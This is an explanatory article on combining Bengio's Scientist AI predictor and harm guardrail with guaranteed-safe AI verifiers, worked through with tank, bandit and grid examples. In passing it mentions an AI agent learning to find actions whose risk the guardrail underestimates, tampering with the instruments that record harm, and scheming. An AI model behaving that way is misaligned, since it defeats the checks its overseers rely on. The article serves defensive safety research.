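# Combining Scientist AI with guaranteed-safe AI: bounded engineered systems and open-world questions

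## The two designs and the scope each is built for

Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are research proposals in AI safety. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, similar in spirit to the certification regulators require for aircraft and nuclear plants. Scientist AI is a proposed AI that estimates the probability of statements about the world, and its designers mean to train it to have no goals of its own. Both proposals took shape in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has contributed to both.

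Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI both respond to the limits of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. Testers learn something definite when they find a fault but rather little when they find none, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Guaranteed-safe AI is meant to close that gap with mathematical proof about a model of the world, and Scientist AI with a forecaster that people or other programs can consult before they act.

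### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues define a system as guaranteed safe if three components together produce a quantitative guarantee about it. The world model describes mathematically how the surroundings respond to the system's actions. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, or how probable a bad outcome may be. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The definition adds that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, and that the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, including too many possibilities rather than too few where it can. This coverage requirement largely determines where the method is practical.

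An appendix gives the precise definition. It uses a set A of actions, a set S of world states, and a set O of observations. The AI system is a policy π, which maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and its output may be a range. A guaranteed-safe system is a bundle ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which the verifier's output falls inside a permissible set. The definition places no condition on where π came from, so π can be a neural network that nobody understands.

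As a toy example of how the parts work together, suppose a controller manages a 100-litre water tank. Each minute, it adds 10 litres if the level is below 50 and none otherwise, while the household draws off 0 to 8 litres. The specification is that the tank never overflows or runs dry. A tank that starts between 42 and 60 litres always stays in that range, so it meets the specification. From any level in the range below 50, it gains 2 to 10 litres in a minute and ends between 44 and 60. From 50 or above, it loses 0 to 8 litres and ends between 42 and 60.

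The band is a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the specification is met and is easier to check than to find. Finding a certificate for a real controller can take enormous effort, but the program that checks a formal proof can be a few hundred lines long, so people don't have to trust whatever found the certificate. A nondeterministic model describes the household's behaviour. It lists the possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, so the guarantee must hold for all of them. The 8 litres is a disturbance bound, the largest outside shock that the certificate allows for.

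If a pipe bursts and drains 30 litres a minute, the tank empties even though the proof contains no error, because the proof assumed that the household never draws more than 8 litres. Every guarantee in this family depends on its assumptions in the same way, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much this weakens the assurance. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a step every minute, that lower bound drops to about 37 per cent in under 17 hours. To keep it at 99 per cent for a year, ε would have to be around one in fifty million.

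One way engineers deal with this is to declare an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work and to which its safety claims apply. For a driverless car, these might be certain roads in certain weather. Another is to use a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driverless-car example, if the assumptions fail, the monitor switches control to a backup system that keeps to a smaller set of safety rules based on weaker assumptions. The car needs a backup because switching off its controller at speed would be unsafe.

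The definition also doesn't require the guarantee to be a full proof. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of failure, or even an estimate of that bound that is certain to become correct only as computing power grows without limit. Scientist AI might be able to supply such an estimate long before it could supply a proof.

### How good a world model has to be

Because the safety guarantee depends on the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of creating one by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

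| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world sit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic cause-and-effect models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
| 3 | Probabilistic cause-and-effect models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full |
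| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law |
| 5 | No model at all, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The ranking leaves out how likely each route is to succeed, and the top of the scale is hard to reach for anything but hardware and software. A learned Bayesian model, which is what Scientist AI would contribute, belongs at level 2, though Dalrymple and colleagues allow it level 4 "if the model passes additional checks". One can imagine such checks for a model of a circuit. But proving that a model of how a town responds to a factory closure soundly simplifies the laws of physics is infeasible for now, and level 3, which requires experts to read the whole model, seems the highest it could realistically reach. One system can mix levels, with strong models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people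 around it.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI began as a rule for acting under uncertainty. Early in 2024, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) proposed that an AI should keep track of every hypothesis that fits the evidence reasonably well and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. Later that year, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) restated the idea in the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, with bounds on harm that a verifier could use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented the full proposal, and Bengio then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system. LawZero launched with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI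 Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design.

The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement, with some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the output 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which words come next, and people write many things that are false. So the designers want to sort the training data first. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed code go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date, and the Predictor has to work out whether the claim is true. Training rewards the Predictor for fitting this fixed data and never for the effects its answers have once someone reads them,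 a property the designers call consequence-invariance. They hope this approach will produce a system that can forecast what schemers will do without learning to scheme. Much of this is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting step must achieve but leave the algorithm for later.

The Predictor tries to approximate a number computed from the posterior, the probabilities assigned to hypotheses after taking the data into account. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, which favours simple theories. Multiplying that weight by the probability of the data under the hypothesis, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior. Suppose there are two theories, and the second takes 10 more bits to state, so it starts 1,024 times less probable. If it makes the observed data 2,048 times more probable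 than the first theory does, it ends up twice as probable, with a posterior of two thirds against one third. If an action has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm under the second theory and a 3 per cent chance under the first, the forecast is the weighted average, 21 per cent. A conventionally trained network might have settled on either theory and reported 30 or 3 per cent with equal confidence. Averaging cannot correct for misspecification, where none of the models under consideration is true. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the class contains at least one correct model, and they defend the assumption by allowing hypotheses of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

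The guardrail blocks any action or answer whose predicted risk of harm is too high. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates the probability of some listed harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail compares the two as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. Log-odds make the check sensitive to rare disasters. A rise in risk from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as 6.9, while a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as 0.4. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts success at 55 per cent and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30 per cent, so the guardrail withholds the prediction. The same check can screen the actions another AI proposes.

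Releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, can change the outcome the answer describes. A prediction that does this is called performative, as when a published election forecast changes how people vote. The Predictor therefore has to include the release of its own forecast among the causes it models.

Scientist AI offers a weaker and different kind of assurance than a certificate. It is designed to produce probabilities that approach the posterior as computing power grows. It also comes with an argument that training is unlikely to give the Predictor dangerous hidden goals of its own, but this argument does not cover other sources of danger.

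### Where the scopes really differ

Roughly, guaranteed-safe AI is for bounded, engineered systems and Scientist AI is for open-world questions, whose answers may depend on facts, people or events that no fixed list of variables contains. Whether a pump will overfill a tank is a bounded question. An example of an open-world question is whether closing a town's hospital will cause deaths over the next ten years, because the answer depends on who moves away, what the next government does and many other factors nobody has thought to list.

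There is good evidence for the simple summary that guaranteed-safe AI is built for bounded engineered systems and Scientist AI for open-world questions. In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme to make guaranteed-safe AI work in practice. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), promised a demonstration "in at least one narrow domain" and suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. Most of these are cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical or operational processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still includes such systems in its listed goals, though the programme has since turned towards cybersecurity. For Scientist AI, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 of estimating the probability of an answer to "any question".

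Nothing in the 2024 definition of guaranteed-safe AI limits it to narrow systems. The examples from Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots, an AI that diagnoses disease, and a "climate agent" whose geoengineering plans verifiably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Dalrymple also hoped that the British programme would show the way to a "universal solution" for many uses of AI. Narrow systems are where guarantees are feasible now, as the household robot example illustrates. The robot must ensure that no harm comes to humans, but the world model sketched for it covers home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot, and leaves out the humans. The definition requires the model to cover every relevant effect, so the robot does not yet qualify and would need a model of people to do so. The British programme's thesis also requires teams of humans to audit the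 model before anyone relies on it, which further limits how much the model can cover, because people can only audit so much.

Scientist AI can also be asked narrow questions, such as whether it will rain in one city on one day or whether a given pump will fail within the hour. Its breadth is so far an ambition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on theories confined to one domain and short enough for a small network to generate. The hoped-for applications of the two designs also overlap. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names medicine and climate change, which are both on the guaranteed-safe list.

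The overlap reflects Bengio's involvement in both. He co-wrote the 2024 paper, which counts his own agenda among the central examples of guaranteed-safe AI, and in August of that year he became scientific director of the British programme. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes the two lines of work as closely aligned, so they should not be read as rivals with separate domains.

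The two designs differ in how much people must specify beforehand. A verifier cannot start until people have defined the states, actions and observations, and a harmful event missing from the list of states cannot count against the system. The Predictor needs no such list. It accepts any well-formed statement short enough to process and returns a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This makes it attractive for open-world questions, but the probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A probability of 0.05 for rain in Montreal rests on a long weather record, while the same probability for riots after a change in the law may rest on very little. The deployment layer can withhold an answer when the uncertainty is large, but only if it recognises the uncertainty. An engineer who doubts a certificate can run the check again, whereas anyone who doubts a probability has to rely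 on how the Predictor was trained and how well it has done on questions whose answers are already known.

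## What Scientist AI could supply to a verifier

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI leaves open who or what writes the world model, and it allows a distribution over many models in place of one. Scientist AI could therefore supply candidate world models weighted by their posterior probabilities. It could also supply something smaller, either an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm or a list of hazards and assumptions for people to check.

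### Candidate world models

The inputs are data about the system and a description of the variables that matter. The output is a collection of cause-and-effect models, sampled so that a model with twice the posterior probability appears twice as often. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues plan to sample the models with generative flow networks. These are neural networks trained to generate objects in proportion to a score, here the posterior, rather than to find the single best one.

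A collection of models is safer than the single best model because a controller trained on one model's predictions will find some plans that score well only because that model is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call these "false treasures". For example, if a model of the water tank wrongly predicted that the pump would refill the tank instantly, the best-scoring plan might be to let the tank run almost dry. A rival model with a slow pump would expose the mistake.

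The verifier can check the policy against each sampled model separately. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) lists methods by Cubuktepe and colleagues and by Badings and colleagues that sample a model's unknown parameters and derive a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which holds up to a small error with a stated confidence. Suppose 3,000 sampled models all pass. If models carrying more than 0.1 per cent of the posterior would fail, the chance of 3,000 passes would be below 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This gives 95 per cent confidence that models carrying at least 99.9 per cent of the posterior pass. The true model could still be in the remaining 0.1 per cent, and if the posterior is wrong, the verifier's result will reflect that error.

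The verifier can also check a set of models at once. Researchers often do this with Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In an uncertain MDP, each probability might be an interval, such as 2 to 6 per cent, and the policy has to meet the specification whatever the true probabilities within those intervals. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, point out that this approach usually treats each probability as a separate unknown, even when one hidden quantity affects many of them. For example, a delivery robot's chance of slipping may depend on the same floor friction in every corridor, so a slip in one is evidence about all the others.

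Schnitzer and colleagues therefore write the probabilities as formulas with shared parameters and find which parameter values fit the observed frequencies. The exact set of values is hard to compute with, so they enclose it in simpler, slightly larger shapes, which keeps the guarantee sound. Their uncertainty estimates were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals. This suggests it would be sensible for Scientist AI to propose the formulas and for measured frequencies to narrow the parameters. The guarantee would then depend on the formulas being right, but not on the posterior.

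Scientist AI faces two obstacles in supplying models to a verifier. First, its generator may miss good ones. Bengio and colleagues compare training it to searching for all the world's mountains with very poor eyesight and only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, which would help most with well-studied machinery. Second, the Predictor works with statements, while a verifier needs states, actions and transition probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which include random choices and can be read and audited by experts. Someone would still have to check that the program matches the statements.

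The models may also be valid only within a certain range. Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to favour theories that require less computation, much as chemists use approximations instead of solving the equations of quantum physics for a large molecule. The verifier must be given the limits within which such an approximation works, and those limits would become part of the operational design domain.

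For this handover to work, engineers need to know the domain's variables, because a verifier can check a rule about the tank's level only in models that contain the level. They need to measure outcomes often enough for the data to favour one model over another. They also have to write the harm as a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely do this for harms such as a collision or a drone leaving a safe region. Harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to define this way, because whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it.

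### An upper bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues work out how a system could give the verifier a bound on the probability of harm instead of a model. The system takes the data so far, a proposed action with its context, and a yes-or-no definition of harm. It outputs a number that should be at least as large as the true probability. The verifier only has to compare this number with the risk people have agreed to accept.

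The posterior average can't serve as this bound because it can be lower than the true risk. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the member with the correct theory is in a minority that expects disaster, the committee's average estimate of the risk will be too low. Using the most alarmed member's estimate would always be safe, but a large enough committee will have someone who objects to everything. The paper's two main bounds are ways to decide which theories are plausible enough to count.

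Both bounds assume that the true model is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. The simpler bound also assumes that observations are drawn independently from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. With enough such data, the true model ends up with the highest posterior and stays there. The rule is then to report the harm probability of the model with the largest product of posterior and harm probability.

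To prove this, let the chosen model have posterior p and harm probability h, and let the true model have p* and h*. The chosen model has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so p × h is at least p* × h*. The true model has the highest posterior, so p* × h is at least p × h. Therefore p* × h is at least p* × h*, and dividing by p* shows that h is at least h*.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed for the bound to hold, so a user can't tell whether it holds yet. The assumption that observations are independent is also unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

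The second bound drops the independence assumption. The true model may then never have the highest posterior, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing one divided by the true model's posterior to a share price that does not rise on average. If the share had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, people could profit on average by buying it and selling at that point, which contradicts that premise.

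The resulting rule ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the likelier models. If α is smaller than δ times the true model's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the kept set contains the true model at every moment, and the highest harm probability that any kept model assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true harm probability of that action.

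However, nobody knows the true model's prior, and Scientist AI's preference for short theories could make it tiny. A model that takes 1,000 bits to write, about a line or two of text, has a prior of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰¹. The theorem would then require an even smaller cut-off α, and the kept set could include an enormous number of far-fetched models. In a bounded domain, engineers can instead draw up a shortlist of models. With 1,000 candidates of equal prior, α only has to be below δ/1,000, but the shortlist must contain the true model.

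### How the cut-off decides the answer

Suppose engineers want to run a pump at a new setting, and the harm is a burst pressure vessel. They have three models with equal priors.

| Model | Posterior | Probability of a burst | Product | Posterior after ten trials without a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.917 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.083 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

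The average risk is the sum of the products, about 0.006, and most of it comes from model C. If the engineers drop every model with a posterior below 0.05, the worst-case risk is model B's 0.01. If they keep all three models, the worst-case risk is 0.5. With an acceptable risk of 2 per cent and the same data, they would approve the new setting using the average or the worst case without model C, but reject it using the worst case across all three models. The rule for independent data picks model C, which has the largest product, and also gives 0.5.

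The theorem for dependent data relates the cut-off α to a confidence level of 1 − δ. With equal priors of one third, α must be below δ/3. At 95 per cent confidence, α can be just under 0.0167, which is high enough to exclude model C, so the bound is 0.01. At 99 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so model C stays in and the bound rises to 0.5. The switch happens at 97 per cent because, if model C were true, the probability of its posterior ever falling to 0.01 would be at most 3 per cent. Neither the theorem nor the posterior determines which confidence level to use, so the engineers have to choose one based on how cautious they want to be.

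More data can make the choice much less important. Suppose the engineers run the pump at the new setting on a test rig where a burst would hurt nobody. Model C gives each trial an even chance of a burst, so every trial without one roughly halves its weight relative to model A. After ten trials without a burst, model C's posterior probability is about 1 in 100,000 and the average risk is about 0.0009. The bound is then 0.01 even at 99.99 per cent confidence.

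Model B is much harder to eliminate. Cutting its odds against model A by a factor of ten would take about 230 trials without a burst, because the two models predict nearly the same thing on any one trial. The oracle paper gives the general rule for independent data. The logarithm of the true model's odds against a rival grows on average by a fixed amount per observation, and that amount measures how differently the two models predict.

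Trials also leave the posteriors unchanged if the models make the same predictions about them. If model C predicted bursts only in a hard frost, a thousand summer trials would leave its posterior at about 0.01. Bengio and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a true and a false model differ only in their predictions for the first observation. If that observation favours the false model, no later data can correct the error.

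The pump can be tested in a cold chamber, and Scientist AI might suggest this itself, because the 2025 proposal includes an experiment generator that favours experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. But nobody can repeatedly close a town's hospital to observe the effects, so a model like C could keep a posterior of 0.01 indefinitely. The bound would then depend on a cut-off that the evidence can't help anyone choose.

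### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown average payouts. Their bandit has ten levers, each described by ten binary features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible models, all with equal priors. Each payout is the lever's mean plus random noise. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the mean payout of the best lever in a typical episode, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

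The agent chooses levers for up to 25 turns, favouring those with a high expected reward. Before each turn, a guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated risk of an explosion is above a limit. Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails based on the posterior average, the two bounds and, as a benchmark, the true risk. They ran 10,000 episodes at each of several limits.

At low limits, both the benchmark and the posterior average almost eliminated explosions. At a limit of 10 per cent per turn, even the guardrail that used the true risk allowed many, because an agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. So a limit on single actions must account for the number of actions.

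With the dependent-data bound, the guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At intermediate values, the bound performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The independent-data bound was about as cautious as the dependent-data bound with a very low α, even though its assumptions were false here.

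A separate test measured how often the dependent-data bound was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely models, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous levers, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For levers with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

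The experiment used a domain about as favourable to the method as possible. The true model was on the list, the harm was a one-line formula, and the list was short enough to search in full. Even so, no value of α made the cautious bound clearly better than the plain average. The theorem is sound, but the experiment gives little reason to think the bound would be a better guardrail.

Outside such a setting, a neural network would have to approximate both the posterior and the search for the plausible model that predicts the highest risk. The oracle paper lists the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, since an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. A true upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, while an estimate that becomes correct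 only with unlimited computing power is level 6. A bound from an exact posterior would be close to level 9, but one from a neural network would probably start at level 6.

This handover requires less of the verifier than a full model does, but it needs much the same kind of domain. The candidates must be few enough to search, the data must distinguish between them, and each must give harm a definite probability. How people record harm also matters. Bengio and colleagues compare a model of when harm occurs with a model of when the instruments record it. While the instruments work, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. A small enough α will probably keep both in the set, and the system could then avoid tampering with the instruments if the first model counts tampering as harm. Engineers can easily check a pressure gauge against a second gauge, but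 there is often no similar way to check whether a policy has made people worse off.

### Hazards and assumptions for people to check

Scientist AI could also act as a critic while people do the modelling. Given a description of the system, the assumptions behind the world model, and the harm to avoid, it would list statements about what could go wrong, each with a probability. The 2026 design already has most of the parts. Its Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and its Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Bengio and colleagues intend these statements to improve the forecast and let people audit it, but the same statements could serve as a list of hazards.

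Engineers would have to change the model or the system before the verifier could make use of such a list. For the water tank, the list might include a burst pipe, a sticking inlet valve and a sensor that misreads the level. The engineers could raise the disturbance bound to cover the burst pipe, add the sticking valve to the nondeterministic model, and install a runtime monitor for the sensor. They would then rerun the verifier, and if the old certificate no longer worked, they would learn this before the tank failed.

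The Predictor could also estimate how likely a certificate's assumptions are to hold. Suppose the tank's proof relies on three assumptions holding for a year, and the Predictor gives a 2 per cent chance that the household draws more than 8 litres in some minute, a 1 per cent chance that the pump delivers too little, and a 0.5 per cent chance that the sensor misreads. The chance that at least one assumption fails can't exceed the sum, 3.5 per cent, however the failures are related. The tank should therefore stay within its limits all year with probability at least 96.5 per cent. This combines the two designs, because the proof establishes what follows from the assumptions that the Predictor assesses. But the three numbers are estimates, not upper bounds, and the sum leaves out the risk from any assumption that nobody listed.

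A critic could help with the specification too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different results. For example, a tank that holds 2 litres and is starting to suck air into its outlet satisfies "the tank never runs dry" but violates "the tank never falls below 5 litres". An engineer who sees that case can decide which rule to use. If the wording is still ambiguous, under the 2025 proposal Scientist AI would weigh every plausible interpretation, and an action could fail the check even if it is dangerous under only some of them.

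This handover requires less of the domain than the other two. The variables don't have to be known in advance, because part of the purpose is to find missing ones, and people can recognise a hazard without a formula for harm. Each statement only needs to be definitely true or false. But the data must contain signs of the hazards, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether a finite dataset holds enough information to identify those hazards from the posterior. So the list can reveal gaps in a model but can't establish that the model is complete.

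People also need to be able to act on the list. Engineers could work through several dozen ways a water tank might fail, but a list about closing a town's hospital could run to thousands of statements. A verifier couldn't use those statements until somebody had built a formal model that contained them.

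## Bounded systems: a grid controller worked through

An electricity grid is about as good a setting for Scientist AI and a verifier as we are likely to find. Engineers know the main variables, measure them many times a second and can write the harm as a formula. Frequency is the most important variable here. A grid like Britain's runs at 50 Hz, and its large generators turn in step with that frequency. If a power station fails, the other generators make up the shortfall from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

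Albustami, Taha and Johnson note in *Power System CBFs* (2026) that a frequency deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can trip protective relays, which disconnect equipment and in severe cases cause a blackout. They add that operators check their controllers almost entirely by simulating a handful of chosen faults, so other faults go untested. A certificate is supposed to cover every fault up to a stated size.

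### One certificate from start to finish

Suppose a battery has to steady a grid that carries 30 GW. The gigawatt figures in this example are assumptions to keep the arithmetic easy. The grid's inertia constant is 4 seconds, so its spinning machines store enough energy to supply the full 30 GW for 4 seconds, or 120 gigawatt-seconds. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a fall of 1 Hz, which is 2 per cent of the normal 50 Hz, releases about 4 per cent of the stored energy, or 4.8 gigawatt-seconds. An imbalance of P gigawatts therefore changes the frequency by P/4.8 Hz per second.

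When the grid frequency drops, motors in pumps and fans slow down and draw less power, which helps a little. In this example, demand falls by 0.75 GW for every hertz of that drop.

The specification is that the frequency stays within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz. The disturbance bound is 1.8 GW, so the shortfall or surplus of power can vary in any way as long as it never exceeds that. The battery supplies k gigawatts for each hertz the frequency is below 50 and absorbs the same amount for each hertz above. The question is how large k has to be to meet the specification.

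Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz and w the shortfall in gigawatts. The world model is one equation:

4.8 × dx/dt = −w − 0.75x − kx

To leave the permitted band, the frequency has to pass through 49.5 or 50.5 Hz, so it is enough to check those two values. At 49.5 Hz, x is −0.5, demand has fallen by 0.375 GW and the battery is supplying 0.5k GW. The frequency can't fall any further if these add up to at least 1.8 GW, the worst shortfall the bound allows. This requires 0.375 + 0.5k ≥ 1.8, so k must be at least 2.85 GW per Hz. At that minimum k, the battery supplies 1.425 GW when the frequency reaches 49.5 Hz. The calculation at 50.5 Hz is the same with the signs reversed.

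The certificate is the band from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, and the verifier checks it with two lines of arithmetic that anyone can repeat. Because the model is nondeterministic, the result holds for every pattern of shortfalls up to 1.8 GW, including ones nobody would think to simulate. If 1.8 GW is lost at once, the frequency starts to fall at 0.375 Hz per second. It passes 49.74 Hz after one second and 49.52 Hz after four, then approaches 49.5 Hz without reaching it. With no battery, it would cross 49.5 Hz after about a second and a half.

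The answer does not depend on the 4.8. With half as much inertia, the grid's frequency would fall twice as fast, but the battery's output would also rise twice as fast, so 2.85 GW per Hz would still be enough.

That only works because the battery in the model has no delay. If the battery acts on a slightly old reading, taken at 49.6 Hz, it supplies 1.14 GW instead of 1.425 GW when the grid reaches 49.5 Hz. The grid is then 0.285 GW short, so the frequency keeps falling for the moment. The battery may well catch up before any harm is done, but the two-line check no longer proves it. A proof that allows for delay must include the battery's recent readings in the state. Inertia then matters a great deal, because it determines how far the frequency moves before the battery responds.

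The model also assumes that the battery never runs out of energy. The certificate has no time limit, but supplying 1.425 GW for 15 minutes takes about 356 megawatt-hours. In practice, other power stations would have to take over before the battery was empty, and the proof would have to cover the handover. The model uses a single frequency for the whole grid, although frequency differs from place to place in the first seconds after a fault. It also represents the behaviour of millions of customers with one fixed number, 0.75.

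### What Scientist AI could add

For a disturbance bound of D gigawatts, the derivation above gives a response of at least 2D − 0.75 GW per Hz and a battery that can deliver D − 0.375 GW at the limit. To choose D, engineers could ask Scientist AI's Predictor for the probability of a statement such as "the grid's imbalance will exceed 1.8 GW at some point next year", then repeat the question with larger figures. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

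| Disturbance bound | Predicted chance of a larger imbalance within a year | Battery response needed | Battery power at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 GW | 3% | 2.85 GW per Hz | 1.425 GW |
| 2.4 GW | 0.5% | 4.05 GW per Hz | 2.025 GW |
| 3.0 GW | 0.1% | 5.25 GW per Hz | 2.625 GW |

The first extra 0.6 GW of battery cuts the predicted risk by 2.5 percentage points, and the next 0.6 GW cuts it by only 0.4. People still have to decide how much battery is worth the price, but they can see how much each addition would reduce the risk. If they choose the smallest battery and the grid then loses 2.4 GW, the frequency falls below 49.5 Hz in just under two seconds and keeps falling towards about 49.33 Hz.

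Correlated faults are probably where a good predictor would help most. Suppose two power stations each produce 1.2 GW and fail suddenly in one hour out of 10,000, or about once a year. If the failures are independent, both stations will fail in the same hour about once in 11,000 years, and a bound of 1.8 GW looks generous. But if one in ten of the first station's failures also brings down the second, perhaps because they share a transmission line, a double failure happens about once in 11 years. That is a thousand times as often, and it can't be inferred from the stations' individual failure rates.

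Records can also take a long time to show whether the stations fail independently. A double failure that happens on average once in 11 years has about a one-in-six chance of not occurring in 20 years. An engineer who looked only at that 20-year record might conclude that the stations were independent. Scientist AI could also draw on network diagrams, storm reports and accidents on other grids, such as the one in Britain in 2019, when several generators disconnected after a lightning strike.

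Sensor errors enter the proof in a similar way. If the battery's reading can be wrong by e hertz, it may read 49.5 + e when the frequency is really 49.5. The response then has to be at least 1.425/(0.5 − e). With an error of up to 0.02 Hz, this comes to 2.97 GW per Hz, which is a small increase. With an error of up to 0.1 Hz, it is 3.56 GW per Hz. The Predictor could estimate how likely the error is to exceed whatever figure the engineers choose. If a sensor sticks at 50 Hz, however, the battery does nothing, and no value of k helps. If the Predictor rated that as likely, the engineers would need a second sensor and a new model that included both.

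Engineers already make estimates like these from reliability statistics, so the gain from Scientist AI depends on whether the Predictor identifies causes that their statistics miss. Errors in the Predictor's estimates for the rarest events would also be very hard to detect. If it gave a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent when the true risk was 1 per cent, ten years of operation would most likely pass without an incident at either rate.

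### Barrier functions and learned certificates

The band worked as a certificate because the grid had only one variable. With more variables, engineers use a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. One barrier function for the battery is 0.25 − x². If the number never decreases when it is at zero, the system can't leave the safe region.

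A control barrier function is a barrier function for a system whose controller can still choose what to do. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) defines it by requiring that in every state some permitted action keeps the function's value from falling faster than a limit that depends on the remaining margin. One could, for instance, let the margin shrink each second at a rate no greater than its present size. At 49.7 Hz, with the worst shortfall of 1.8 GW, the battery would then have to supply at least 0.30 GW, compared with 0.86 GW under the proportional rule. At 49.5 Hz, both rules require the full 1.425 GW. The barrier function therefore lets the battery supply less power while there is margin left, but the 0.30 GW depends on the grid's inertia, whereas the proportional rule's 2.85 GW per Hz does not.

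Engineers can turn this condition into a safety filter, a program that sits between a controller and the machine. The filter lets a command through if it satisfies the condition and otherwise changes it as little as possible to make it do so. The controller can be any neural network.

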